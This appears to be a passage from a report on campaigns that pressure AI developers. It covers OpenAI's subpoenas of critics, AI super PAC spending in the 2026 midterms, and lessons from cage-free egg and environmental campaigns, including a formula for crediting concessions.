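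Encode objected and handed over no documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. In October, Kwon announced that the evidence-gathering stage was over and that most of his questions remained unanswered. OpenAI could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas if the answers had been important to its defence, but it does not appear to have done so. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The outcome therefore did not depend on who had funded his supporters.

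OpenAI also made its critics better known. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53, then described the subpoena in a thread that spread widely. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. National news organisations were now reporting on The Midas Project, which had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. Futurism reported that Johnston was still telling the story in a 2026 interview.

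Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw it as a drawback that reporters wrote about the subpoenas instead of the restructuring. The public record is skewed towards groups that fought back, because a group that quietly dropped its criticism would not have made the news. Johnston said the tactic might have worked on him if he had been less experienced. A suit for damages, such as the one a pipeline company brought against Greenpeace, can threaten a group's existence, but AI developers don't appear to have brought one against campaigners.

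### Political spending

Some industry leaders have also spent money against lawmakers who might give campaigners the rules they want. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports light national regulation that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among its largest donors (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The Brockmans donated their own money, though critics often describe Leading the Future's network as funded by OpenAI. The super PAC has one affiliate for each party and a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money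 Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

The Leading the Future network spent more than $8 million in a June 2026 Democratic primary against its main opponent, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an ally. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the aim was to frighten lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. Defeating a well-known legislator might do that even if the winner holds similar views.

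WIRED reported in the spring that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Many had left-leaning audiences interested in family and lifestyle. Two labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the sponsor, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

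The Midas Project made a more serious allegation, that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site where AI bots posed as reporters to collect damaging information about AI safety advocates and critics of the technology companies. If true, this would be direct retaliation against campaigners. But the claim comes from Leading the Future's opponents, and The Tech Oversight Project repeated it without giving the funders' side. Leading the Future does not appear to have responded publicly.

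The network won most of its midterm races but also suffered setbacks. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, many in safe seats, with two races undecided. The AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Some winners did not share the network's views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

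When asked about the results, Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and urged those who support it to build a broad coalition. His advice was reasonable, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First, which supports stricter AI rules, though Anthropic later said its donations could not be used to influence federal elections. Amodei also funds the group. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, including about $15 million for Bores, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. The funding helps campaigners who want regulation, but it comes partly from one of the five companies they are trying to change. A group that came to depend on it would find it harder to attack Anthropic, much as a charity with an OpenAI grant might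 hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

### What decides the response

How much a critic can cost a company explains a good deal of how the company responds. In the restructuring dispute, OpenAI conceded most to the two officials who could have delayed billions of dollars of investment. It offered community groups a fund that it could easily afford. It subpoenaed small groups that could hurt it mainly by persuading those officials, and the subpoenas could make that work slower and more expensive without risking the deal.

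Disagreement inside a company can also affect how it responds to critics. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although Brockman, his company's president, had been one of the main donors. Google's managers do not seem to have been similarly divided when they fired the Nimbus protesters. Dissent does not always change a company's response, however, and Kwon did not apologize after Achiam criticized the subpoenas.

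A rival's restraint can lead a company to copy it or to do the opposite. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators the day Amodei made it, because refusing would have made OpenAI look careless. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed a contract instead. A company has more reason to copy a rival's restraint when no large customer will reward it for doing the opposite.

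Lawsuits make companies less willing to admit fault and let them demand information from critics. OpenAI could not have subpoenaed anyone without Musk's suit. The four nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 now face the possibility of similar demands, which would have much stronger legal justification because the nonprofits are parties to the case. They claim standing on the grounds that they had to divert resources, so the companies can reasonably ask to see how they spent their money.

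## Cage-free egg campaigns as a model

Tyler Johnston, who received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, came to AI from animal advocacy. When he launched The Midas Project in 2024, he wanted it to grow the way animal groups had. Those groups first persuaded local restaurants to stop serving foie gras and eventually got McDonald's to phase out eggs from battery cages, which give each hen less space than a sheet of paper. The results of cage-free campaigns are unusually easy to measure, so AI campaigners can see what worked and consider how much they can copy.

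### From private request to public pledge

The best-known group running cage-free campaigns is The Humane League, an American organisation that leads the Open Wing Alliance. By 2025 the alliance had 84 member organisations working in more than 72 countries, according to The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025).

Cage-free campaign groups target companies that buy eggs, such as supermarkets, restaurant chains, hotels and caterers. Shoppers know these companies, but few could name the farm their eggs come from. The groups first negotiate in private, asking the company to publish a pledge to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date. They launch a public campaign only if the talks stall. They end the campaign when the company gives in, and sometimes take down their public material in exchange for regular progress reports.

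The alliance then uses each signed pledge to put pressure on the company's rivals. Its annual report compares companies within five sectors and sorts them into "Early Birds", which are keeping their pledges, and "Bad Eggs", which are not. The comparison puts pressure on a hotel chain that refuses to change to explain why other chains could.

Outsiders can rarely follow a campaign from start to finish, because the talks are private and the public material may disappear. But the dates of the pledges show how quickly companies followed one another. McDonald's pledged to go cage-free in 2015. Target, Trader Joe's and Ahold did so in February 2016, followed by Kroger, Safeway, Delhaize, Save A Lot and Aldi in March and Walmart in April.

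Kroger promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025 and missed the deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Campaigners have therefore returned to public pressure. *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement* (Cervini, 2026) urges Animal Equality's supporters to demand that the company get rid of the cages. Asking Kroger to keep a promise is easier than asking it to make one, but campaigners now have to campaign again for a concession they had already won.

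### Pledges made and pledges kept

By the end of 2018 companies had made more than 413 cage-free pledges in the United States and more than 1,060 elsewhere, according to Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*. The cage-free share of the American laying flock rose from 5.7%, or just under 17 million hens, at the start of 2016 to 19.8% in June 2019. On 1 July 2026 the country had 148.8 million cage-free hens (US Department of Agriculture [USDA], 2026), about 48% of the 312 million hens laying eggs for eating (USDA, *Chickens and Eggs*, 2026).

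Companies mostly kept the earlier pledges. The Open Wing Alliance tracked 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*). By July 2025 they had fulfilled 92% of their pledges, up from 89% a year before (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*).

Companies did worse at the next deadline. *Tactics In Practice* (Polanco, 2026), a study for the research group Faunalytics, found that by 2 February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64% of the pledges due before that year. The two studies may not count pledges in the same way, and some companies may have been slow to report. But many large American companies had chosen 2025 as their deadline, and bird flu had disrupted the egg supply in the preceding years.

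Counting pledges can also make the campaigns look more successful than they were, because a hotel counts as much as a national supermarket chain. Rethink Priorities estimates that full compliance would have required 210 to 270 million cage-free hens in the United States by 2026. The actual number is 55% to 71% of that, and some of those hens lay eggs for companies that made no pledge.

Some companies did what they promised. Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's say that all their eggs are now cage-free, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026). Others appear to be withdrawing. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* accuses Unilever, Aldi Süd, Norwegian Cruise Line, Wyndham Hotels, LSG Group and Le Pain Quotidien of abandoning their pledges. It says that some have removed deadlines from their websites and others have stopped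 reporting progress, but it doesn't specify which. The Open Wing Alliance had praised Unilever in August 2025.

The campaigns don't account for all of the growth. Ten states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and companies selling there had to change anyway. Faunalytics notes that surges in pledges may also be due to legislation, so their timing doesn't prove that campaigns caused them.

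### How many hens a dollar reached

Šimčikas (2019), who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, estimated that campaigns between 2005 and 2018 would affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life for every dollar spent. The estimate covers both hens and chickens raised for meat. For hens alone, the calculation works like this:

hen-years per dollar = hens moved out of cages × share of the promise kept × years the change lasts ÷ cost

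He first estimated how many hens supplied the companies that had pledged, then subtracted those that would have been cage-free without any campaign. Based on state laws and the cage-free share before the campaigns, he estimated that 18% to 26% of eggs in the United States would have been cage-free anyway. This left 240 to 390 million hens worldwide. He expected companies to keep their pledges for 48% to 84% of the hens, and the change to last 4 to 36 years, with an average of 15. The campaigns had cost $36 million to $84 million, including undercover investigations of farms.

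The midpoint of each range and his average for the years give 315 million × 0.66 × 15 ÷ $60 million, or about 52 hen-years per dollar.

The weakest part of the estimate is how many years the change lasts. The estimate falls to 14 if the change lasts only 4 years and rises to 125 if it lasts 36. A campaign has no further effect once a law would have forced the same change, and nobody knows when that would have happened. The other ranges are also Šimčikas's judgements, informed by evidence but not measured.

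He left out the cost of making companies comply after 2018. Compassion in World Farming, another group that runs these campaigns, attributes half the total cost of a pledge to follow-up, which would halve the estimate. He also left out about $25.7 million that campaigners spent on ballot measures in California and Massachusetts, though those measures also covered pigs and calves. The estimate is an average over past spending, including spending on the easiest targets. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the campaigns, has put the value of additional spending on farm animals at about a fifth of his average.

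Even a tenth of the middle figure would be about five years of a hen's life per dollar. That helps explain why people who compare charities by results wanted to try the method elsewhere.

### The weaker record on meat chickens

Many of the groups behind the cage-free egg campaigns soon used similar tactics on behalf of chickens raised for meat, known as broilers. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies for five changes, covering space, living conditions, breeds, slaughter methods and outside audits. The results were very different from those of the egg campaigns.

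| | Cage-free eggs | Broilers |
|---|---|---|
| US pledges by the end of 2018 | More than 413 | More than 107 |
| Estimated spending, 2005–2018 | $36–84 million | $16–42 million |
| Share of the promise Šimčikas expected companies to keep | 48–84% | 1–94%, average 24% |
| Pledges due before 2026 that companies had kept by 2 February 2026 | 64% | 6% |

Šimčikas's forecasts assumed that campaigners would spend little on enforcement, so 6% is a poor result even by his low expectations.

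Higher-welfare chicken was harder to campaign for than cage-free eggs. The public finds it harder to understand, and it would probably cost more. Because higher-welfare breeds grow more slowly, farmers must also keep more birds at any time to produce the same amount of meat. By 2018 seventeen American poultry producers and processors, including Perdue, one of the largest, had promised to meet the demand for such birds, but supply alone was not enough to make the buyers follow through.

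The broiler campaign is a warning for people hoping to apply the method to AI. The same movement could not repeat its cage-free success with the same industry when it asked for something more expensive and complicated.

### Whether AI campaigners can copy it

Johnston argued for copying the method on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. One commenter thought animal advocacy and AI were less alike than he suggested. The commenter said animal campaigns seemed to have influenced only companies that sell to the public, whereas a coding agent such as Cognition's is sold mainly to businesses. The commenter also expected AI companies to care more about losing staff and about regulation than about their public image.

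Johnston replied that animal groups had done best with caterers, which sell to institutions. A hospital or university can move a contract worth millions, so losing one as a client hurts a company more than losing a shopper. He added that campaigners had won 586 pledges from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, though he acknowledged that some of the manufacturers sold under their own brands. The commenter conceded the point.

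But a university presses its caterer partly because its students care about hens, while few of a bank's customers ask how its coding agent was tested. Cognition's silence fits the commenter's doubts better than it fits Johnston's reply, although one small campaign can't settle the question.

The broiler results support the former Humane League campaigner's objection to using the method on AI developers, but only for demands that are expensive to meet. AI campaigners can also make demands that cost companies little.

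### Six features of the cage-free ask

Cage-free campaigns asked for a change that egg producers could afford. Converting the American egg industry would cost producers around $7 billion by Šimčikas's estimate, but they could spread this over a decade and pass much of it on to buyers. Publishing a safety report costs an AI developer very little. Google produced a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro within three weeks of the release, after critics noticed it was missing. Pausing training is expensive, and no leading developer paused in response to the 2023 open letter asking for it.

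An inspector can see whether a barn has cages, although the liquid egg in processed food is harder to trace. Anyone can see whether an AI developer has published a safety framework, but outsiders cannot directly see whether the developer follows it. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex turned into an argument over what OpenAI's framework meant. An outside evaluator with an employee's level of access would be the closest equivalent to a barn inspector, but OpenAI has so far offered less access than it promised.

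Animal campaigners had more than a thousand companies to choose from, so they could leave a stubborn one for later and return with a list of competitors that had signed. The Midas Project had only sixteen companies to grade on their Seoul promises. Asking for a published policy still suits a field this small, because publishing one doesn't put a company behind rivals that haven't. An AI developer that pauses alone falls behind, whereas a supermarket can go cage-free without worrying that a competitor's caged eggs will put it out of business.

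Brand loyalty is weak in both markets. Someone unhappy with one supermarket can usually shop at another, and chatbot users can switch even more easily. Easy switching helps campaigns whose demands a rival company already meets. QuitGPT could recommend Claude because Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI reworded its contract within days. Campaigners who want all frontier training to stop have no such alternative to recommend, because no maker of a leading chatbot has stopped.

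Polling cited by The Humane League found that 85% of American adults oppose battery cages, so campaigners mainly had to tell people which companies were responsible. The 64% who think AI is developing too fast have a less specific complaint. Campaigners can probably use public agreement most easily when people can picture the harm, as they could when Grok altered photographs to undress women and children. X restricted Grok's public account about three weeks after the practice spread, though governments were also threatening the company. Like the broiler pledge, a missing safety framework is much harder to picture.

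A later law can lock in a campaign's gains, and Šimčikas points out that companies that have promised to go cage-free no longer have a financial reason to oppose a law requiring it. Laws helped pledges too, since California voters had approved a ban on battery cages in 2008, years before McDonald's made its pledge. Similarly, several AI developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53, a bill Encode worked on, made them compulsory for large developers. But OpenAI, which already had a framework, still asked California for an easier way to comply.

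Federal lawmakers could also undo such gains. In 2013 and again in 2018, animal groups fought the King Amendment, which would have overridden state farm animal laws. AI campaigners face the same danger from proposals for a national standard that would replace stronger state rules.

### Time

Most cage-free pledges gave companies about ten years. A distant deadline makes a pledge easy to sign, especially for executives who may have left before then. Johnston saw that AI campaigners have less time, and a developer that promised to publish its safety tests in 2036 would be committing to almost nothing.

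Promises to pause are also easy to make while the danger seems distant, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge much as some food companies allegedly removed their deadlines. Animal campaigners respond by publishing companies' progress every year and resuming campaigns against those that fall behind. AI campaigners who win such a promise would need to budget for the same work and ask for progress reports every few months.

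## Environmental campaigns as a model

Environmental groups have pressured companies through their customers, users, owners and financiers. Some of the companies they pressured over energy now build AI, so campaigners can see how well those companies kept their promises once the AI boom made that expensive.

### Home Depot and old-growth wood

Home Depot was the largest retailer that the Rainforest Action Network pressured in its campaign against old-growth logging. According to Herrera in *RAN30*, the network's account of its first 30 years, the company controlled close to 10% of the world's lumber market.

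The campaign against Home Depot lasted about two years. A coalition that included the Sierra Club and Greenpeace held five national days of action between 1997 and 1999. Activists hung a giant banner at the company's headquarters and took over store intercoms, according to Multinational Monitor. The network also lobbied large shareholders and fought plans for new stores at city council meetings, as edie reported. In August 1999 Home Depot's chief executive promised that by the end of 2002 the company would stop selling wood from endangered areas and would prefer certified wood. Three months earlier, a shareholder proposal to phase out old-growth wood had won only 11% of the vote, according to Trillium Asset Management, which co-sponsored it.

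Home Depot broke an earlier promise to the Rainforest Action Network, which helped provoke the protests of October 1998 (Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*). It did better with its second promise, cutting its purchases of Indonesian lauan, a tropical wood, by 70%, according to TTJ's *Do better on sustainable wood, greens tell Home Depot*. But it planned to keep importing lauan, and the network complained that it had failed to lead the market away from old-growth wood. Some 23 years after the pledge, the promise was still in place but nobody had made Home Depot improve it, and NRDC's *Home Depot* accused the company of a "hands-off approach" to its forest policy while scientists and other companies moved on.

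### Facebook and coal

Greenpeace's Unfriend Coal campaign used Facebook's own platform to put pressure on the company for nearly two years. It centred on a Facebook page that gathered 700,000 supporters, by Greenpeace's count, and set a world record for comments in a day. Supporters did not have to quit Facebook to take part, and other users could see their complaints. Chatbot users can't easily do the same, because their conversations are private.

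Greenpeace campaigned for Facebook to plan a phase-out of coal power at its data centres and to choose new sites for their access to clean electricity. It ended the campaign on 15 December 2011, according to the press release in Common Dreams' *Facebook Commits to Clean Energy Future* (2011). Facebook had adopted a policy stating a preference for clean power when choosing sites, as Greenpeace's *Facebook 'friends' renewable energy* describes. Eco-Business' *Greenpeace declares victory over Facebook data centers* pointed out that the agreement had few measurable goals and included several things Facebook was already doing.

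Facebook later went well beyond it. In 2021 it announced that its operations were "supported by 100 percent renewable energy", a goal it had set in 2018 (Facebook's *Achieving our goal*). This usually means that a company buys as much renewable power over a year as it uses, not that all its data centres run on renewable power. Wind and solar power had also become much cheaper by then, so Greenpeace can claim only some of the credit.

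### Exxon's board

Engine No. 1, an investment fund that owned 0.02% of Exxon, tried to change the company by replacing directors. In December 2020 it wrote to the board that Exxon had performed badly and had no credible plan for a world that uses less carbon. It nominated four directors in January 2021, according to CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board*, and shareholders elected three of them that May, although Exxon campaigned hard against them.

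The fund won because much larger investors, including BlackRock and State Street, backed it, and Exxon's uneven finances helped persuade them (Axios, *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat*, 2021). MSCI (2021) added that the board had too few people with industry experience. The fund would probably have lost if it had complained only about the climate.

Exxon changed less than the headlines suggested it would. Good (2021), in *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats*, expected no wholesale change in strategy, partly because Exxon was already moving towards several of the fund's demands. Two years later Andrew Logan of Ceres, an investor network, told Sustainable Investor that the contest had a material effect on a company that had refused for 20 years to set even a simple emissions target. Others saw little change. Exxon did adopt a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations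 by 2050, but the goal excludes emissions from the fuel its customers burn. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

A fund could not repeat this at Meta, Alphabet or Anthropic, whose founders could outvote it. Microsoft and Amazon have no such protection, and both own large stakes in leading developers. But their investors have little financial reason to oppose management while AI is raising their revenue.

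### Divestment

Divestment campaigners ask institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The movement spread across American universities from about 2011, and Harvard, one of its main targets, refused until 2021. By 2023 campaigners had counted about 1,600 institutions, with roughly $40 trillion in total assets, that had made some commitment to divest. Most of those assets were never in oil or coal.

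Selling shares does a company little direct harm, because someone else buys them. Jonathan Berk of Stanford and Jules van Binsbergen of the University of Pennsylvania calculated that divestment changes companies' cost of capital too little to affect what they invest in. The stronger argument for divestment is that it damages a company's reputation. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University argued in 2013 that stigma would hurt fossil fuel companies more than the sales themselves, by making politicians more willing to regulate them and others more wary of working with them. The effect of stigma is plausible but hard to measure. Oil companies kept producing more oil, though coal companies found it harder to borrow.

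AI developers ought to be more vulnerable than oil companies to a loss of capital, because oil companies can pay for new wells out of profits while developers keep raising money. But investors have shown no sign of staying away, and Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had forecast.

### Clean power after the AI boom

Greenpeace praised Google in 2011 for investing in clean energy, and by 2021 Facebook, Google and Microsoft had all made climate promises for 2030.

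| Company | Promise for 2030 | Latest annual change in emissions | Status of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | Net zero across operations and suppliers | Up 45% | Under review |
| Google | Net zero, after halving emissions from their 2019 level | Up 18% | Kept |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits | Up 25% | Kept |

Google's emissions are now 81% above their 2019 level, according to ESG Dive, so the company would have to cut them by more than 70% to reach its target of half the 2019 level by 2030. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) attributes the rise to AI infrastructure, which is growing faster than Google can make its data centres more efficient. Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, the largest increase in its history. The company estimates that its emissions would have been five times larger without its clean energy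 contracts and more efficient equipment, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026).

Part of the rise in Microsoft's reported emissions came from a better way of counting. The company stopped buying short-term certificates that had let it subtract emissions on paper, and put the money into longer-term projects that add clean power to the grid (The Spokesman-Review's *In the AI race, Microsoft's emissions jump* (2026)). A campaign that looked only at total emissions would penalize Microsoft for that decision. Emissions from capital goods, such as servers, chips, concrete and steel, also rose, from 6 million to 9 million tonnes.

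Meta has retreated furthest. In November 2026 it said it was "re-evaluating" its 2030 net-zero goal because demand for AI infrastructure had grown faster than almost anyone had projected. It has contracted more than 30 gigawatts of clean power, but only about 12 are running, according to Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026). Clubic's *Meta réévalue son objectif zéro émission nette pour 2030* (2026) says Meta agreed to finance ten gas plants for its largest data centre campus, in Louisiana, and then left RE100, a pact whose members commit to using only renewable electricity.

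About three-quarters of Meta's 11.8 million tonnes came from making servers and other data centre equipment, which Greenpeace's demands about electricity had not covered. Campaigners can win a promise about one source of harm while another grows larger. A rule covering only released AI models, for example, would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

### When climate targets expire

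Most corporate targets remain in place after the public attention that prompted them fades. A 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change* by Shirley Lu of Harvard Business School and two co-authors examined 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports how many of those targets were missed and how many disappeared. The rest were met.

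| Outcome in 2020 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it or moved it into the future | 320 | 31% |

In 2017, Finnair promised to cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from its 2013 level. Its financial statements in 2020 did not mention that target but included new ones for 2025 and 2045.

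Of the 320 vanished targets, 117 could be checked, and 63% of those companies would have missed them. If that rate held for all 320, about 290 companies in the whole sample missed their targets, more than three times the 88 that admitted it. Companies also had little to fear from admitting failure, since a search of two business news databases found coverage of only three of those 88.

AI campaigners have an easier job, since they have a handful of companies to watch and reporters who are interested in all of them.

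### Pressing buyers, lenders and insurers

Home Depot and Facebook could meet campaigners' demands by selling different wood and buying different electricity, but Exxon could not meet its critics' larger demands without selling less oil. A demand that an AI developer delay a model resembles those made of Exxon because it concerns the company's main product. A demand that the developer publish its safety tests is closer to the one Home Depot faced.

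Environmental groups got around some companies' resistance by going to the businesses they depended on. AI developers have equivalents of all of these.

- Companies, universities and governments buy access to models. They would lose a lot by leaving a developer, but could ask for outside safety testing as a condition of a new contract.
- Banks and other lenders finance data centres. A lender could ask for the same condition, as Citigroup once accepted environmental terms on its loans under pressure from the Rainforest Action Network.
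- Insurers cover buildings and legal claims. Climate campaigners have persuaded dozens of insurers to restrict cover for new coal projects, which are hard to finance without it.

Campaigners have hardly tried to put pressure on AI companies through their customers, lenders or insurers. One small example is a petition at the University of Edinburgh that asked the university to cancel a ChatGPT contract. AI safety groups don't appear to have organised a campaign aimed at a developer's lenders or insurers. Several American insurers asked regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, but they did so to protect themselves, not in response to campaigners.

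Insurers may be the most promising of the three. A bank that finances a data centre mostly cares whether the tenant pays its rent, which a tenant with a dangerous model can do as well as any other. An insurer that covers a developer's legal liability would lose money if the developer's agents broke into another company, so it already has a reason to ask how they are tested. This would work only if developers need the cover, and the largest can afford to pay most claims themselves.

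### Data centres on the ballot

People who live near proposed data centres have done more to physically obstruct the industry than any safety campaign has. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the following three months (Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025)). Only 8 of the 17 projects in the second period were blocked outright, and the rest were delayed. Some of the increase may reflect more news coverage, since Data Center Watch relies on public documents, and the far larger number of data centres that companies were proposing by then.

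On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts put the number of measures slightly higher. In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78% voted to ban data centres larger than 25 megawatts, which blocks a $2 billion project Amazon had planned. Few ways of putting pressure on companies this large take so little effort. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* also describes how residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, got a similar ban onto the ballot with 229 valid signatures, 17 more than they needed.

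The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of voters rejected a measure prompted by a data centre that Applied Digital is building. The company had first considered nearby Fargo, and Oracle is to be the eventual customer. *US midterms* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) reports that the mayor and the local chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and that construction had begun less than a month after residents learned of the project. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide further measures on 1 and 15 December (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

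Each local ban hurts a developer only a little, because companies can build elsewhere and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review adds that limits on new construction may make existing data centres more valuable, which would help the companies that built first. Still, enough bans could make computing power scarcer and more expensive, and so slow the training of new models.

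Voters who oppose data centres are mostly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. A company can address those worries by paying for its own power supply, and then train whatever models it likes. The Rainforest Action Network fought Home Depot's new stores to change the company's wood policy, so it could stop once the policy changed. AI safety campaigners can join local opposition to a data centre, but they can't call it off, just as they can't call off an attorney general's lawsuit.

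### The judgment against Greenpeace

In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay about $667 million to Energy Transfer, which built the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Thousands of people had protested against the pipeline in 2016 and 2017 in support of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which feared for its water supply. The jury found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts and published false statements that harmed the company's reputation. Greenpeace says it had little or no involvement in the protests.

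Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million, and on 2 November 2026 he refused Greenpeace a new trial (KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026)). Greenpeace (2026) said it would appeal to the state's supreme court. In May, that court had ruled 4–1 that Greenpeace International could not argue in a Dutch countersuit that the North Dakota case was unfounded, though it can pursue other complaints (The National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026)). Greenpeace USA has reported assets far smaller than the sum it owes (WTOP News' *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026)).

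A much smaller judgment would force most AI campaign groups to close. A thousandth of $345 million is more than four times The Midas Project's 2024 income. Groups that publish accusations, as it does, risk defamation claims if they get a fact wrong, and groups that organise protests could be sued over the behaviour of people they don't control. Most would probably win, since American law protects a great deal of angry speech. But they would have to pay for a defence first, and The Midas Project has already failed to find an insurer.

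A campaign group's legal protection also depends on where the company sues. In California, where most of the leading developers are based, defendants can ask a judge to dismiss weak suits over public speech early, and can recover their legal costs from the company if they succeed. North Dakota had no such law when Energy Transfer sued there. A group that makes accurate claims and campaigns near its target's headquarters is therefore fairly well protected, but it may not be if it joins a protest against a data centre in another state.

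## How concessions are counted and credited

Greenpeace declared victory over Facebook in 2011, although the company was already doing some of what it promised. To decide how much credit a campaign deserves, observers have to estimate from indirect evidence what the company would have done without the campaign.

### What the evidence can prove

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A protest can't have caused a decision that came before it, so observers can use dates to rule out a campaign as the cause. Dates are much weaker evidence that a campaign worked, because the same event often provokes both the campaign and the change. Outsiders also tend to know only when a company announced a decision, not when the company made it. For example, OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 but announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes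 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A company's explanation for a concession is most believable when it embarrasses the company. Executives like to appear to have acted on principle, and admitting that a boycott worked would invite another. They may still thank critics when doing so makes them look open-minded.

Internal documents are usually better evidence, because employees write them for colleagues, not the public. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how staff made Greg Brockman retreat over political spending. But leakers choose which documents to release, and even insiders may not see the decision itself. Alex Turner describes his own petition in detail in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, but he had to guess why Google signed its Pentagon contract.

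Observers can also compare a targeted company with a similar one that campaigners left alone. If both made the same change, a new law or a market trend probably explains it better than the campaign does. But there are only five main targets, and they differ in their owners, customers and finances, so no single comparison proves much.

Political scientists combine these kinds of evidence in a method called process tracing. The investigator lists the possible causes, works out what else should have happened if each were the real one, and looks for it. For example, if a boycott changed a contract, executives must have known about the boycott before they changed it. Finding that they didn't know would rule out the boycott as a cause, but their knowing proves little, since they would have known anyway. An email in which the chief executive orders the change because subscribers are leaving would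 be nearly conclusive. The lack of such an email proves little, because outsiders rarely see one even when it exists.

### Three scales

A concession can be graded on three scales.

- How much changed. A small change affects wording or disclosure, a medium one costs the company some money or power, and a large one affects its main product or who controls it.
- How likely the change was anyway.
- Whether it lasted.

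The second scale is the hardest, and some invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose a change had a 40% chance of happening without a campaign and a 60% chance with one. Out of every 60 times the change follows such a campaign, it would have happened anyway 40 times, so the campaign deserves a third of the credit. In general,

credit = (b − a) / b

where a is the chance of the change without the campaign and b is the chance with it. A campaign that raises the chance from 5% to 25% deserves 80% of the credit when it wins. Both campaigns add 20 percentage points, although the first wins more than twice as often. A group's number of victories is therefore a poor measure of how much it has achieved.

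If a pressure's credit depends on what would have changed without it, the shares of credit don't have to add up to 100%. When any one of three pressures would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so none gets credit. When all three were necessary, each gets full credit. Two groups can therefore both honestly claim credit for the same concession.

### OpenAI's reversal of May 2025

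OpenAI's announcement that its nonprofit would stay in control came 26 days after the EyesOnOpenAI petition and 18 days after the date on *Not for Private Gain*. But the attorneys general, the only critics who could block the deal, were already investigating, so the nonprofit would probably have kept some form of control even without the petitions.

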